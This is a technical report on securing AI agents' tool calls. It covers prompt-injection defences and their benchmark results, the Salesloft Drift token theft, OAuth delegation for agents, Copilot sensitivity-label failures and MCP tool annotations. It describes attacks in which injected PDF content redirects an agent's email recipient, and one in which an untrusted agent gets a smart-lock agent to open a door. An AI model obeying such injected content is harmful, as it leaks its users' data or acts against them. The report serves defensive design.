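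AuthorityFlow divides each result into parts and decides which part may determine each argument. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, tested it on 144 pairs of clean and attacked cases, where the attacker leaves the user's intended action alone and changes only an argument. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Attack success | Utility without attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
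| None | 57.6% | 81.9% |
| CaMeL | 2.1% | 39.6% |
| DRIFT | 37.5% | 79.9% |
| AuthorityFlow | 5.6% | 73.6% |

DRIFT scored almost perfectly on AgentDojo but did worse against these attacks. AuthorityFlow's result may be optimistic because the researchers built the benchmark around the problem it addresses. They didn't test AuthGraph.

A value can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with anything. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent looks in the company directory and picks the legal team's address. The directory is a legitimate source, so a check on sources alone could accept the address.

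Their system, IntentFlow, compares the value itself with a record of what the user authorised. In 50 cases of this kind, a check on sources allowed all 50 wrong calls, while IntentFlow blocked them all and completed all 50 matching legitimate tasks. A simplified version of CaMeL's check also blocked the 50 wrong calls, but it rejected 16 legitimate ones because the user had written a name or description instead of the exact value.

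This test made IntentFlow's task considerably easier, because the benchmark supplied the correct record of the user's intent and the researchers had compiled a directory by hand to translate phrases like "my manager" into addresses. Ameur and colleagues didn't run AuthGraph, whose planner might have excluded the directory as a source.

IntentFlow mostly protects arguments that determine whom or what a call reaches. In the main benchmark, it stopped all 134 attacks on those arguments but let through 24 of 32 attacks on content, such as the subject of an email.

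AuthGraph would also struggle to catch the leaks that Dong and colleagues studied. The customer's age came from the customer's profile, which is the right source, but the agent should have left the argument empty. None of the planner's four options means "leave this empty".

### Dana's request decides the answer

With AuthGraph, the verdict on request C depends on what Dana asked for:

| Dana's request | Where the recipient may come from | C (to an outside address, after the PDF) |
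| --- | --- | --- |
| Send Omar a payroll summary | her request | deny |
| Send a payroll summary to an outside address that she types | her request | allow, if the address matches |
| Send a payroll summary to the contact in the supplier's PDF | `open_attachment` | allow, even if an attacker changed the contact |
| Read the supplier's PDF and do what it says | whatever the planner decides after reading the PDF | may allow |

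The table assumes that the planner chooses sensible sources. The first row also requires some judgment, because Dana wrote "Omar" and the tool needs an address. A model has to decide whether the name and address match, and it might accept an outside address that begins with `omar@`. Looking up the name in a company directory would be safer.

If Dana asked for a summary for Omar, A and B would both pass. In B, opening the PDF would probably count as a harmless extra step. The plan would require the email's text to come from the payroll file, but a model would check this by looking for injected instructions *in the payroll file*. If the PDF had made the agent alter the summary, the checker could easily miss it.

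As the second row shows, AuthGraph checks only the request and has no data classes, so the payroll summary can go to a friend of Dana's at another company if she types the friend's address. She may have a good reason, or she may be breaking company policy. The company could add the reader sets from FIDES, which would block this email. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* takes a similar approach, defining authorised intent as the part of the inferred request that the organisation's fixed rules permit. Dana's request could then narrow what her agent may do but couldn't give it permission to send payroll data outside the company.

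## The Salesloft Drift token theft: what an identity inventory must hold

A rule about Dana works only if the system can verify that a call comes from Dana or her agent. The evidence is usually a token, a piece of text that an app sends with each request to show that someone has given it access. If a thief sends Dana's token, the policy engine applies Dana's permissions to the thief's request.

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies use to talk to potential customers, to copy data from those companies on a large scale. Drift's owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams.

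### From a code repository to customers' records

Drift connected to its customers' other systems, most importantly Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support cases. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the sequence, based on an investigation by Google's incident response firm, Mandiant:

1. Between March and June 2025, the attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. They downloaded the contents of several repositories and added a guest user.
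2. They entered Drift's cloud environment on AWS and obtained the customers' tokens.
3. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems.

According to SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), the attacker could move from GitHub to AWS because Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, where anyone who controlled the account could use them.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers mainly wanted more credentials and searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys. The attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to open a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. At Elastic, for example, the Salesforce system was unaffected but one email account was exposed.

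Larsen said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that over 700 organisations were potentially affected, while Salesforce said it was a "small number of customers". The 700 figure is better understood as a count of targets than of confirmed thefts, because it includes the identity company Okta, where the attack failed. Nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed their involvement when CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*.

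Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published the most detailed timeline. The attackers logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August and requested a list of every type of object in it. Over the next few days they counted accounts, contacts and users, and studied how the support team handled cases. On 17 August they exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Customers can paste keys and logs into support cases when they ask for help, and Cloudflare later found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text.

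The attackers sent their requests straight to Salesforce and did not need to trick Drift's language model, so the requests would not have passed through a policy engine between the model and its tools. A check at Salesforce's end would have received them, but with a valid token. FORGE's guarantee would not have held either, because it depends on accurate facts, and the engine would have accepted a false one about who was calling.

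### Facts that could have changed the decision

**Expected origin** made the clearest difference. Okta had configured its Salesforce system to accept Drift's token only from certain network addresses, so Salesforce refused the token when the attackers tried it from elsewhere. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this the most important control in preventing the breach. Okta sells identity products, so it has a reason to promote such controls, but the failed attempts in its logs matched indicators that Google had published.

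Other customers could have done the same, since Drift had declared its addresses before the attack and Salesforce supports this kind of restriction. But Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that setting up these restrictions can take days or weeks of testing. The list of allowed addresses also has to be specific, because one of the attackers' addresses belonged to AWS, where Drift ran, and a rule that accepted all AWS addresses would have let them in. Even an exact list might not have helped if the attackers had sent their requests from inside Drift's own environment.

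Bradbury also recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the app that requested it, so a stolen token is useless without the key. One advantage over an address list is that the app can move to another network without anyone updating a rule. DPoP would still fail if the attackers could also steal or use the key.

**Retirement** came too late at the security company Zscaler, which had stopped using Drift in July, for unrelated reasons, but still had a working token in August. Attackers used it to get customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. Zscaler had planned to retire the token at the end of that month, after checking that nothing still depended on it. It could instead have suspended the token in July and restored it if something broke. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes a similar case, in which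 a former Drift customer still had a live token to shut off.

A token's **expiry** doesn't reliably show how long an app will keep its access. An access token may last only minutes, but the app often also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke both types. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its third-party integrations every week. That limits how long a stolen secret works, but the attackers finished the export only about four and a half days after their first login at Cloudflare.

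The inventory should record **breadth of access and purpose** together. Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website contact the company. A chat agent might need to open a support case, but it probably wouldn't need to export the text of all the old ones. Recording the purpose as "website chat" wouldn't have blocked the export by itself. Somebody would have had to turn that purpose into a rule, such as letting Drift create cases but not run bulk exports.

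Recording an **owner** for each token can shorten the time a bad token stays live, because somebody knows what the token is for and can revoke it. It would not have changed how Salesforce responded to any of these requests, and the revocation would probably have come too late for most victims. Cloudflare first heard of the problem on 23 August, six days after the export, and Zscaler's first alert came a week after the thefts had ended.

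The same approach worked again within months. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes how attackers compromised Gainsight, another Salesforce add-on, starting in late October and used its tokens. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again reported no breach.

### Three ways to represent an agent

A company also has to decide whose name goes on the token. Dana's agent could use a shared service account, impersonate Dana, or act under a delegation that names both Dana and the agent.

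| | Shared service account | Impersonation | Delegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject of the token | `office-agents` | Dana | Dana |
| Actor in the token | none | none | Dana's agent |
| Can a rule use Dana's permissions? | no | yes | yes |
| Can a rule restrict the agent more than Dana? | only by restricting every agent on the account | no | yes |
| What the log shows for request A | some agent sent an email | Dana sent an email | Dana's agent sent an email for Dana |

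A shared account recreates the confused deputy problem. The account must be able to open the payroll file for Dana, so an agent working for someone in marketing can open it too. But a service account makes sense when an agent doesn't act for a particular employee. Drift, for example, served anonymous website visitors, who have no Salesforce permissions it could use. It seems to have had its own Salesforce account, since Cloudflare disabled a "Drift user account" after the breach. A company that gives an agent its own account has to keep that account's permissions narrow.

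*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes the other two options, impersonation and delegation. If A impersonates B, then A is "indistinguishable from B" to any service that receives the token. With delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the token shows that A is acting for B.

For Dana's agent, a token exchange with delegation would work like this:

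1. The agent's application holds a token for Dana and another for the agent.
2. It sends both to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens. Dana's goes in a field called `subject_token` and the agent's in `actor_token`. The application also names the service it wants to call and the scope it needs, which is a list of permissions.
3. The server checks both tokens. Dana's may include a `may_act` claim, which identifies who is allowed to act for her.
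4. If the server approves, it returns a new token for that service.

Leaving out the expiry time and a few other fields, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "aud": "https://files.company.example",
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "scope": "read",
  "act": { "sub": "dana-assistant" }
}
```

Here `aud` is the service that should accept the token, `sub` is the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` identifies the agent. If the application sends only Dana's token, the new token can only be used for impersonation, not delegation. Even if the application also sends the agent's token, the standard lets the server decide whether to issue a token that names both Dana and the agent.

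The application should also avoid asking for too much at once. A request can list several scopes and several services, and the resulting rights are every combination of the two:

```
{read, send} × {files, mail} =
    {read files, send files, read mail, send mail}
```

Dana's agent needs only to read files and send mail. Two separate tokens would give it exactly those rights, while one combined token might also let it read her mailbox.

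Delegation alone would not have stopped the Drift attackers. Like an ordinary Drift token, a token that names both Dana and her agent works for whoever holds it, unless the service also checks where it came from or which key goes with it. The authorization server must also authenticate the application that asks for an exchange. Otherwise, Jones and colleagues warn, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others.

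### When one agent calls another

Suppose Dana's assistant asks a separate mail agent to send the summary. The mail agent exchanges the token it received for one that the mail server accepts:

```
{
  "aud": "https://mail.company.example",
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "scope": "send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "dana-assistant" }
  }
}
```

Dana is still the subject. The outer `act` names the current actor, and the `act` nested inside it names the previous one. A longer chain would add more layers, with the earliest agent in the innermost `act`.

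Under the standard, the mail server must base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", which is a significant limit for agents. In the front-door attack on AIOS-AutoGen, an unverified browser agent asked a trusted smart lock agent to open the door. If those agents had used token exchange, the token sent to the lock would have listed the smart lock agent as the current actor and the browser agent as an earlier one. A lock that followed the standard would have had to ignore the browser agent, whereas SEAgent's path rule blocks the call because that agent started the request.

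The token exchange is a better place to check. When the smart lock agent asks for its new token, the browser's agent is still the current actor in the old one, so the authorization server can refuse the exchange because it doesn't allow unverified agents to pass requests to the lock. This works only if each agent exchanges its token. If the browser's agent just sends a text message and the smart lock agent uses its own token, the browser's agent never appears in the chain.

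The chain also does not record which data an agent has read. It can show that Dana's assistant handed the job to the mail agent, but not that the assistant had read the supplier's PDF first. Detecting that still requires an execution graph or labels on the data.

Revoking a token doesn't automatically revoke the tokens obtained from it either. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If Dana's company revokes her assistant's token, the mail agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and one of the standard's examples uses a token that lasts one minute.

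### The overlap of three permissions

Once a system can identify Dana, her agent and the task, it can require all three to have permission:

```
allowed(call) = allowed(Dana) ∩ allowed(agent) ∩ allowed(task)
```

Suppose Dana's agent is one copy of an assistant that the whole management team uses, and she asks it to read the supplier's PDF and then send Omar a payroll summary. A language model drafted the task's permissions and mistakenly included access to the board minutes.

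| Operation | Dana | Her agent | This task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the payroll file | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| Open the supplier's PDF | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| Email Omar | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| Email an outside address | yes | yes | no | deny |
| Read the staff handbook | yes | yes | no | deny |
| Approve an invoice | yes | no | no | deny |
| Read the board minutes | no | yes | yes | deny |

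Each column blocks something that the others would allow or might allow by mistake. The task's permissions stop request C, and the agent's permissions would keep the agent from approving invoices even if a future task included that. Dana's permissions matter most in the last row, because with a shared service account she could have used the agent to read the board minutes, which she can't open herself.

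As with OpenFGA's task permissions, requests A and B both pass, and C fails only because the task names Omar as the recipient.

The overlap would also limit what a thief could do. Someone who stole tokens restricted to this task could read two files and write to Omar, and only until the tokens expired. With the stolen Drift credential, the attacker could export Cloudflare's support cases in bulk.

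An authorization server can work out the overlap when it issues a token, or each service can do so when it receives a call. Working it out in advance makes each check simpler, but the token won't reflect a permission that Dana loses afterwards. The token's scope may also be too coarse. Each service defines the scope values it accepts, so a mail server that only recognises "send" can't enforce "send to Omar". The company would need a more detailed permission, such as those OpenFGA can store for each task.

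### What to record for each agent

The checks above need a record for every agent. A list of this kind is often called an agent registry. For Dana's agent, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | `dana-assistant`, used by no other agent | lets rules and logs single out this agent |
| Owner | the head of finance systems, plus a deputy | gives someone the job of answering alerts and approving changes |
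| May act for | Dana | lets the authorization server refuse to pair the agent with anyone else |
| Purpose | payroll summaries and supplier correspondence | helps a reviewer find access it doesn't need |
| Maximum permissions | read finance files, open attachments, send email | supplies the agent's part of the overlap |
| Credentials | an ID for each token or key, who issued it and who stores it | lets the company revoke all of them after a breach |
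| Expected origin | the company's agent server and its key | lets a service refuse a stolen token |
| End date | when Dana leaves finance, or at the annual review | triggers the removal of its access |

The entry should contain an ID for each credential, never the credential itself, because a registry of working tokens would attract thieves as much as Drift's AWS environment did.

The end date needs to trigger the removal of access. Zscaler knew it had stopped using Drift and had chosen a date for retiring the token, but Salesforce kept accepting the token until then. Okta's requirements for its own suppliers include automatic creation and removal of accounts, partly because attackers often exploit old service accounts with no clear owner.

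A registry also lists only the agents that somebody has registered. To find the rest, the company can check which tokens Salesforce, the email system and every other important service currently accept. It should then assign an owner to any token without a matching registry entry, or revoke it. After the breach, Cloudflare took the more drastic step of disconnecting every third-party integration from Salesforce and reconnecting them one at a time, with new secrets and stricter controls.

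The inventory also needs entries for suppliers' agents, which are easy to overlook. SpecterOps suggests that most customers thought of Drift as just another approved app, although in practice they had extended their trust to Salesloft's cloud. Between February and May 2026, Salesloft added three subprocessors (other companies that handle customers' data on its behalf) for services including Drift, so an entry written in January would have been incomplete by the summer.

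### Standards in 2026

The basic parts of this system are well established, but there is still no finished standard for combining them for agents. In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposed a possible project, and NIST asked for comments on how to identify, authorise and audit agents and how to limit prompt injection.

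The concept paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a talk given in November (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans to follow the paper with a project that demonstrates identification, authentication and authorization for agents. NCCoE, the NIST centre that would run the project, still lists it as soliciting comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper uses "AI".) The number of responses is a sign of interest, but they came from people who chose to comment, so we can't infer from it how many organisations have a complete list of their agents.

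A NIST post based on the comments argues that many of the problems with agents' identities have troubled identity management for decades. The Drift theft supports this view, because an ordinary program with the same tokens would have been just as exposed as an AI chat agent. Delegation between agents is more likely to be a new problem, or at least an old one that has become much more common.

NIST has made more progress on tokens in general. In September, it finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines advise government agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. The Drift customers had trouble in these areas, whether or not the software holding the token was an agent.

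The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has a proposal that deals with agents more directly, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026). McGuinness points out that existing standards supply the `act` field but no consistent way to use it across different types of token, so companies use their own conventions. A rule written for one provider's tokens may therefore fail to identify the agent in another provider's tokens.

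The proposal gives each field a single meaning. The `client_id` field identifies the registered application, `sub` identifies whoever gave the authority, and `act.sub` identifies the actor using it. Dana's company might run one application that hosts fifty agents, so `client_id` alone couldn't identify hers. Another field, `sub_profile`, would give each party a machine-readable classification, so a rule could treat an AI agent differently from a person. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* also applies existing methods for tying a token to its holder's key, a protection the stolen Drift tokens lacked.

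This April 2026 draft is an individual's proposal that has not been adopted as a standard, and its first version was due to expire on 1 November unless someone renewed or replaced it. A company that builds its checks now should expect to translate between different providers' tokens. It should also test how its own services handle the `act` field, because a service that ignores the field will treat a delegated call as Dana's own.

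## Microsoft 365 Copilot and sensitivity labels: what a data inventory must hold

Even when a system can confirm that a call comes from Dana's agent, a rule about confidential data protects the payroll file only if the file is marked as confidential. In offices that use Microsoft's software, the mark is usually a sensitivity label. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions and drafts text using a person's emails, files and chats, is designed to respect these labels. In early 2026, however, it summarised labelled emails that companies had configured it to exclude.

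### From a label to a refusal

A company defines its own labels, such as Public, General and Confidential, and ranks them from least to most restrictive. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, an item can have only one of the company's labels at a time. There are several ways to apply one:

- A person picks the label from a menu. The company can require this before anyone saves a file or sends an email.
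- Software applies or recommends a label when the content meets a condition set by the company.
- The company chooses a default label for unlabeled items, which users can change.

Office apps store the label as plain text in the item's metadata, so it stays with the file wherever someone saves it, and other companies' software can read it.

A company can set a label to encrypt content and give particular people usage rights, such as VIEW (open the item) and EXTRACT (copy text from it), but a label doesn't have to restrict anything. Copilot works with the permissions of the person who asks, so it can't use a file that Dana can't open. If the file is encrypted, Dana also needs the EXTRACT right before Copilot can summarise it for her.

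The company can also write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that excludes items with a certain label from Copilot's answers. As Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, points out, such a rule neither gives nor removes access to the file itself. These are the possible results when Dana, who may open the payroll file, asks Copilot to summarise it:

| Protection on the payroll file | Result |
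| --- | --- |
| A Confidential label and nothing else | summary |
| A label that encrypts the file and gives Dana VIEW only | a link to the file, but no summary |
| A label that encrypts the file and gives Dana VIEW and EXTRACT | summary |
| A Confidential label and a DLP rule that excludes it | a link to the file, but no summary |

The link can be a small leak because a file name such as `redundancies-march.docx` is revealing, much like the refusals that Chinaei studied. Microsoft lists other gaps in the DLP rule. The rule covers only emails sent since the start of 2025, doesn't cover calendar invites, and can't scan files uploaded directly into a prompt. A change to the rule can take four hours to reach Copilot.

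For Dana's three requests, a DLP rule would block too much, because Copilot couldn't write the payroll summary for anyone. Encryption that gives both rights to Dana and Omar would work better. If the email inherits the payroll file's label, Omar can read it in requests A and B, but the outsider who receives it in C can't open it. This protection still works after the email leaves the company. But it treats A and B alike, because a sensitivity label doesn't record whether an outsider could have influenced the content.

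### The fault in Copilot Chat

On 3 February 2026, Microsoft issued service notice CW1226324 about Copilot Chat summarising emails labelled confidential. Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels, according to the notice as quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders appear to have been unaffected. Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January.

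The Stack, a technology news site, saw a log of Microsoft's alerts showing that Microsoft had identified the cause and started deploying a fix within three hours of logging the issue. The fix took much longer to reach everyone. According to TechInformed, it had reached most of the affected environments by 20 February. Microsoft later told The Stack that it had deployed an update to business customers worldwide.

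Microsoft hasn't disclosed when the defect began or how many customers and emails it affected. It can't have undermined these rules for email before mid-2025, because they were extended to email between June and September of that year, according to itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025).

The emails were labeled and customers had set up rules to exclude them, but Copilot used items from two folders without applying those rules. Microsoft said in a statement in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". That may be true of the settings, but they didn't protect the items in those two folders. In FORGE's terms, the facts were accurate but mediation was incomplete.

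Microsoft also said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, since the emails were in the user's own folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* suggests that the emails may have included other people's words, because a sent reply often contains the messages before it. The notice also appeared on a support site for England's National Health Service, which said that no patient information had been exposed, according to TahawulTech.

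The bigger risk was what the user might do with Copilot's answer. After request A, Dana's Sent Items folder contained an email summarizing payroll. If she had asked Copilot in January to draft an update for a supplier, it could have used figures from that email, and she might not have noticed.

Encryption was unlikely to keep Copilot out of these two folders. Microsoft explains that whoever encrypts an item keeps all usage rights to it, including EXTRACT, so Copilot can return the content to that person. Some special kinds of encryption block Copilot entirely. Without one of those, only the DLP rule stopped Copilot from using the confidential emails Dana had written.

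A simple test could have revealed the fault. After the fix, the writer at Office365ITPros sent a confidential message about a made-up "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. A company could put a message like this in every folder, including Sent Items, where confidential emails normally end up after they are sent, and repeat the question after each software update.

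### Oversharing

Copilot can also reveal confidential information even when every control works as designed. This happens through oversharing, where someone has access to a file that the company never meant them to see. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her goals. Copilot finds a restructuring plan and suggests that she prepare for her job to end in February.

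Brenda is fictional, but Michael Bargury told John that his company, Zenity, had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it. Zenity sells software for monitoring agents, so it has an interest in the problem. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

The usual causes are sites shared with the whole company, public links and groups that nobody has reviewed for years. Employees could already open these files, but finding them might have taken hours. Bargury argues that companies had relied on this effort to deter people, and that agents "don't get frustrated or tired". A permissions review before launch would catch some of these mistakes. Poireault (2026) reports in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* that only 43% of organisations with AI agents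 in Microsoft 365 had completed one, according to a study by Syskit.

A DLP rule can hide oversharing without fixing it. In an example from Bertram, an analyst can read confidential board papers because someone added a project group to the library three years ago. A DLP rule would stop Copilot from summarising the papers, but the analyst could still open them. To remove the access, the company has to correct the permissions. Microsoft offers a setting that limits a site to one group, even if other people have older permissions or a shared link.

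Oversharing would also affect the other designs. If someone accidentally shared the payroll file with all staff, OpenFGA would find a valid path from the file to everyone in marketing. A FIDES label copied from the file's access list would name all staff as readers, so FIDES would let Dana's agent email them the salaries.

### An entry for the payroll file

A data inventory therefore has to record who *should* be able to read a file as well as who can. Dana's company might have this entry:

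| Field | Payroll file |
| --- | --- |
| Locations | finance site; backup server |
| Class | Confidential, chosen by Dana on 2 March |
| Owner | head of finance |
| Intended readers | Dana, Omar |
| Actual readers | Dana, Omar, the 2023 audit group |
| Derived data | monthly summaries; search index |

Subtracting the intended readers from the actual ones shows the oversharing:

```
{Dana, Omar, 2023 audit group} − {Dana, Omar} = {2023 audit group}
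```

Software can list a file's actual readers, but a person has to decide who should read it, which is the main reason to record an owner. The head of finance can say whether the auditors still need the file, while an IT administrator would probably have to guess.

Labels can't replace a list of who may read each file. "Confidential" alone, for example, doesn't distinguish a file for Dana and Omar from one for the board. Microsoft has found that labels become noticeably less effective when users have more than five main labels, or more than five sublabels under one of them. Staying within those limits allows at most 25 categories, and even a small office can have more combinations of readers than that.

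The date in the class field matters because the company can change a label's settings, and items that already have the label keep the settings it had when somebody applied it. Two files marked Confidential could therefore have different protection.

### What copies and summaries inherit

Once an agent can write a new document in seconds, the inventory also has to cover data derived from the original file. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest label in the data used, according to Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*. Word had supported some inheritance since 2024. But inheritance still depends on where the data comes from and what form the result takes:

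| Derived data | Label |
| --- | --- |
| Copy of a labeled file | same as the original |
| File generated by Copilot | highest label among the sources |
| Copilot audio summary saved to OneDrive | most restrictive label among the sources |
| Copilot audio summary kept only in a notebook | none |
| Summary of chat messages from a Teams channel labeled Confidential | none |
| Copilot Chat answer using data from an external service | ignores that service's labels |

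The audio entries come from Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026). The channel is an exception because a label on a team or site controls access to that space, and the items inside don't inherit the label. An administrator who labels the finance site Confidential might wrongly assume the payroll file is labeled too.

Choosing the highest label can give the wrong people access. Suppose the payroll file's label lets Dana and Omar read it, and the board minutes have a lower-ranked label that lets Dana and the directors read them. A summary of both gets the payroll label, so Omar can read what it says about the board minutes. FIDES would instead limit the summary to people who can read both files, which here means only Dana.

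Inheritance can also restrict too much. Kusenberg describes it as classification by provenance, with no new assessment of the content. If Dana asks Copilot to copy the next pay date from the payroll file into a staff notice, the notice becomes Confidential too. Someone then has to lower the label, and Microsoft's software prompts them for a reason by default.

Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions in Teams channels, checks whether the person asking has the EXTRACT right, but not whether everyone else in the channel does. If Dana asks it about a correctly labeled payroll file stored in the channel, her colleagues could see the answer even if they can't open the file. Microsoft's documentation mentions a warning to the person asking, but a DLP rule can't stop Channel Agent from summarizing labeled files.

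A search index, like a summary, contains information taken from files, so each result should list the class and readers of its source. These details need updating whenever the source's class or readers change.

### How many files have the right label

A company with thousands of old files can't expect people to label them all by hand. Suppose it has 10,000 files, of which 500 are sensitive, and a classifier that finds 90% of the sensitive files and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

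| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

The classifier makes the right decision for 97.6% of the files. Even so, it misses 50 sensitive ones, and 190 of its 640 flags, or about 30%, are wrong. The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how rare sensitive files are. With *p* as the share of files that are sensitive, *r* as the share of those that the classifier finds, and *f* as the share of harmless files that it flags:

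```
share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / (rp + f(1 − p))
```

If 1% of the files were sensitive instead of 5%, about 69% of the same classifier's flags would be wrong. An error rate measured on one company's files therefore may not apply to another's, even if the classifier recognises sensitive files equally well in both.

The best way to find out is to have people check a random sample that includes files the classifier didn't flag. Checking only the flagged files wouldn't reveal the 50 it missed. The sample also has to be fairly large. About 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen files would be sensitive, and if the classifier found 45 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would still run from about 79% to 96%.

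Data on existing labels is less encouraging, though most of it comes from companies that sell security products. Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026), based on hundreds of Microsoft 365 environments, reports that 97% of sensitive data has no label and that 83% of existing labels are wrong or too low. The 83% figure describes labels already in use, so it isn't an error rate for automatic classification.

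Cyera's numbers depend on its own judgement of which data is sensitive. In the invented example, suppose staff had correctly labeled all 500 sensitive files and no others. A scan with the same classifier would still flag 640 files as sensitive and report 190 of them, or 30%, as unlabeled, and all 190 would be false alarms. False alarms on that scale couldn't explain a figure of 97%, so label coverage in these companies was probably very low.

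*Inforcer report finds major data governance gap among businesses deploying AI* (Todd, 2026) gives figures from a larger group. Inforcer sells software to firms that manage other companies' Microsoft systems, and its platform covers 64,709 of those companies. Among the ones using Copilot, only 16% had both sensitivity labels and a DLP policy. Another 56% were "lacking either", which must mean they had neither, since 84% lacked at least one. The remaining 28% had just one. These figures don't show how many files had labels, because a company can define labels and hardly use them.

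High coverage can be misleading too. If Dana's company made General the default label, nearly every new document could soon have a label without anyone assessing its content. Microsoft warns that both default and mandatory labels can lead to inaccurate labeling if users don't get training.

### Files without a label

The policy engine needs a rule for files without a label. Suppose the company labels the 640 flagged files Confidential, and its agents may not send confidential files outside the company. The effect of the classifier's mistakes then depends on how the engine treats the other 9,360:

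| Treatment of unlabeled files | Sensitive files that agents can send outside | Harmless files that agents can't send outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 50 | 190 |
| Confidential | 0 | 9,500 |

Treating unlabeled files as confidential stops every leak in this example, but it makes the classifier pointless, because all 10,000 files get the same treatment. To make that default usable, a person or a tool has to mark harmless files as safe to share. If the company lets the classifier do this for every file it doesn't flag, the 50 files it missed can leak again.

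It therefore makes sense to distinguish files the classifier has checked from files nobody has assessed. Suppose the classifier has scanned only 8,000 of the files, and the other 2,000 have the same proportion of sensitive ones. Treating those 2,000 as public would expose another 100 sensitive files. Treating them as confidential would block 1,900 harmless files until somebody checked them, which is probably acceptable if the backlog is temporary.

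The engine could also require a person's approval before an agent sends an unlabeled file outside the company. But only about one in 187 of the unflagged files is sensitive, so Dana would probably stop reading the requests carefully before one involved a sensitive file. Many offices would do better to let agents share unlabeled files with colleagues but not with outsiders. The 50 missed files could still reach the wrong colleague, but they wouldn't leave the company.

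Copilot's DLP rule for labeled items doesn't protect unlabeled files, because they have no label to match, though access permissions still apply. Microsoft plans to narrow this gap with a control that keeps sensitive files and emails out of answers from Copilot's Cowork tool even if they have no label. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated release date. The control will depend on earlier classification of the content, so it won't exclude sensitive files that the classifier missed.

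## Model Context Protocol annotations: what a tool inventory must hold

Rules about Dana and the payroll file also depend on facts about her tools. A rule that lets agents use read-only tools without approval works only if somebody knows which tools are read-only. A company can inspect the tools it writes, but many tools now come from outside providers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called a server offers tools to agents. The provider can attach annotations, short statements about how each tool behaves.

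### Four hints and their defaults

Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines four annotations about behaviour, each with a default for when the provider leaves it out:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | the tool may delete or overwrite things, as well as add them | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
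| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | true |

By default, a client (the software that connects an agent to a server) should assume that a tool with no annotations can destroy data and reach the outside world.

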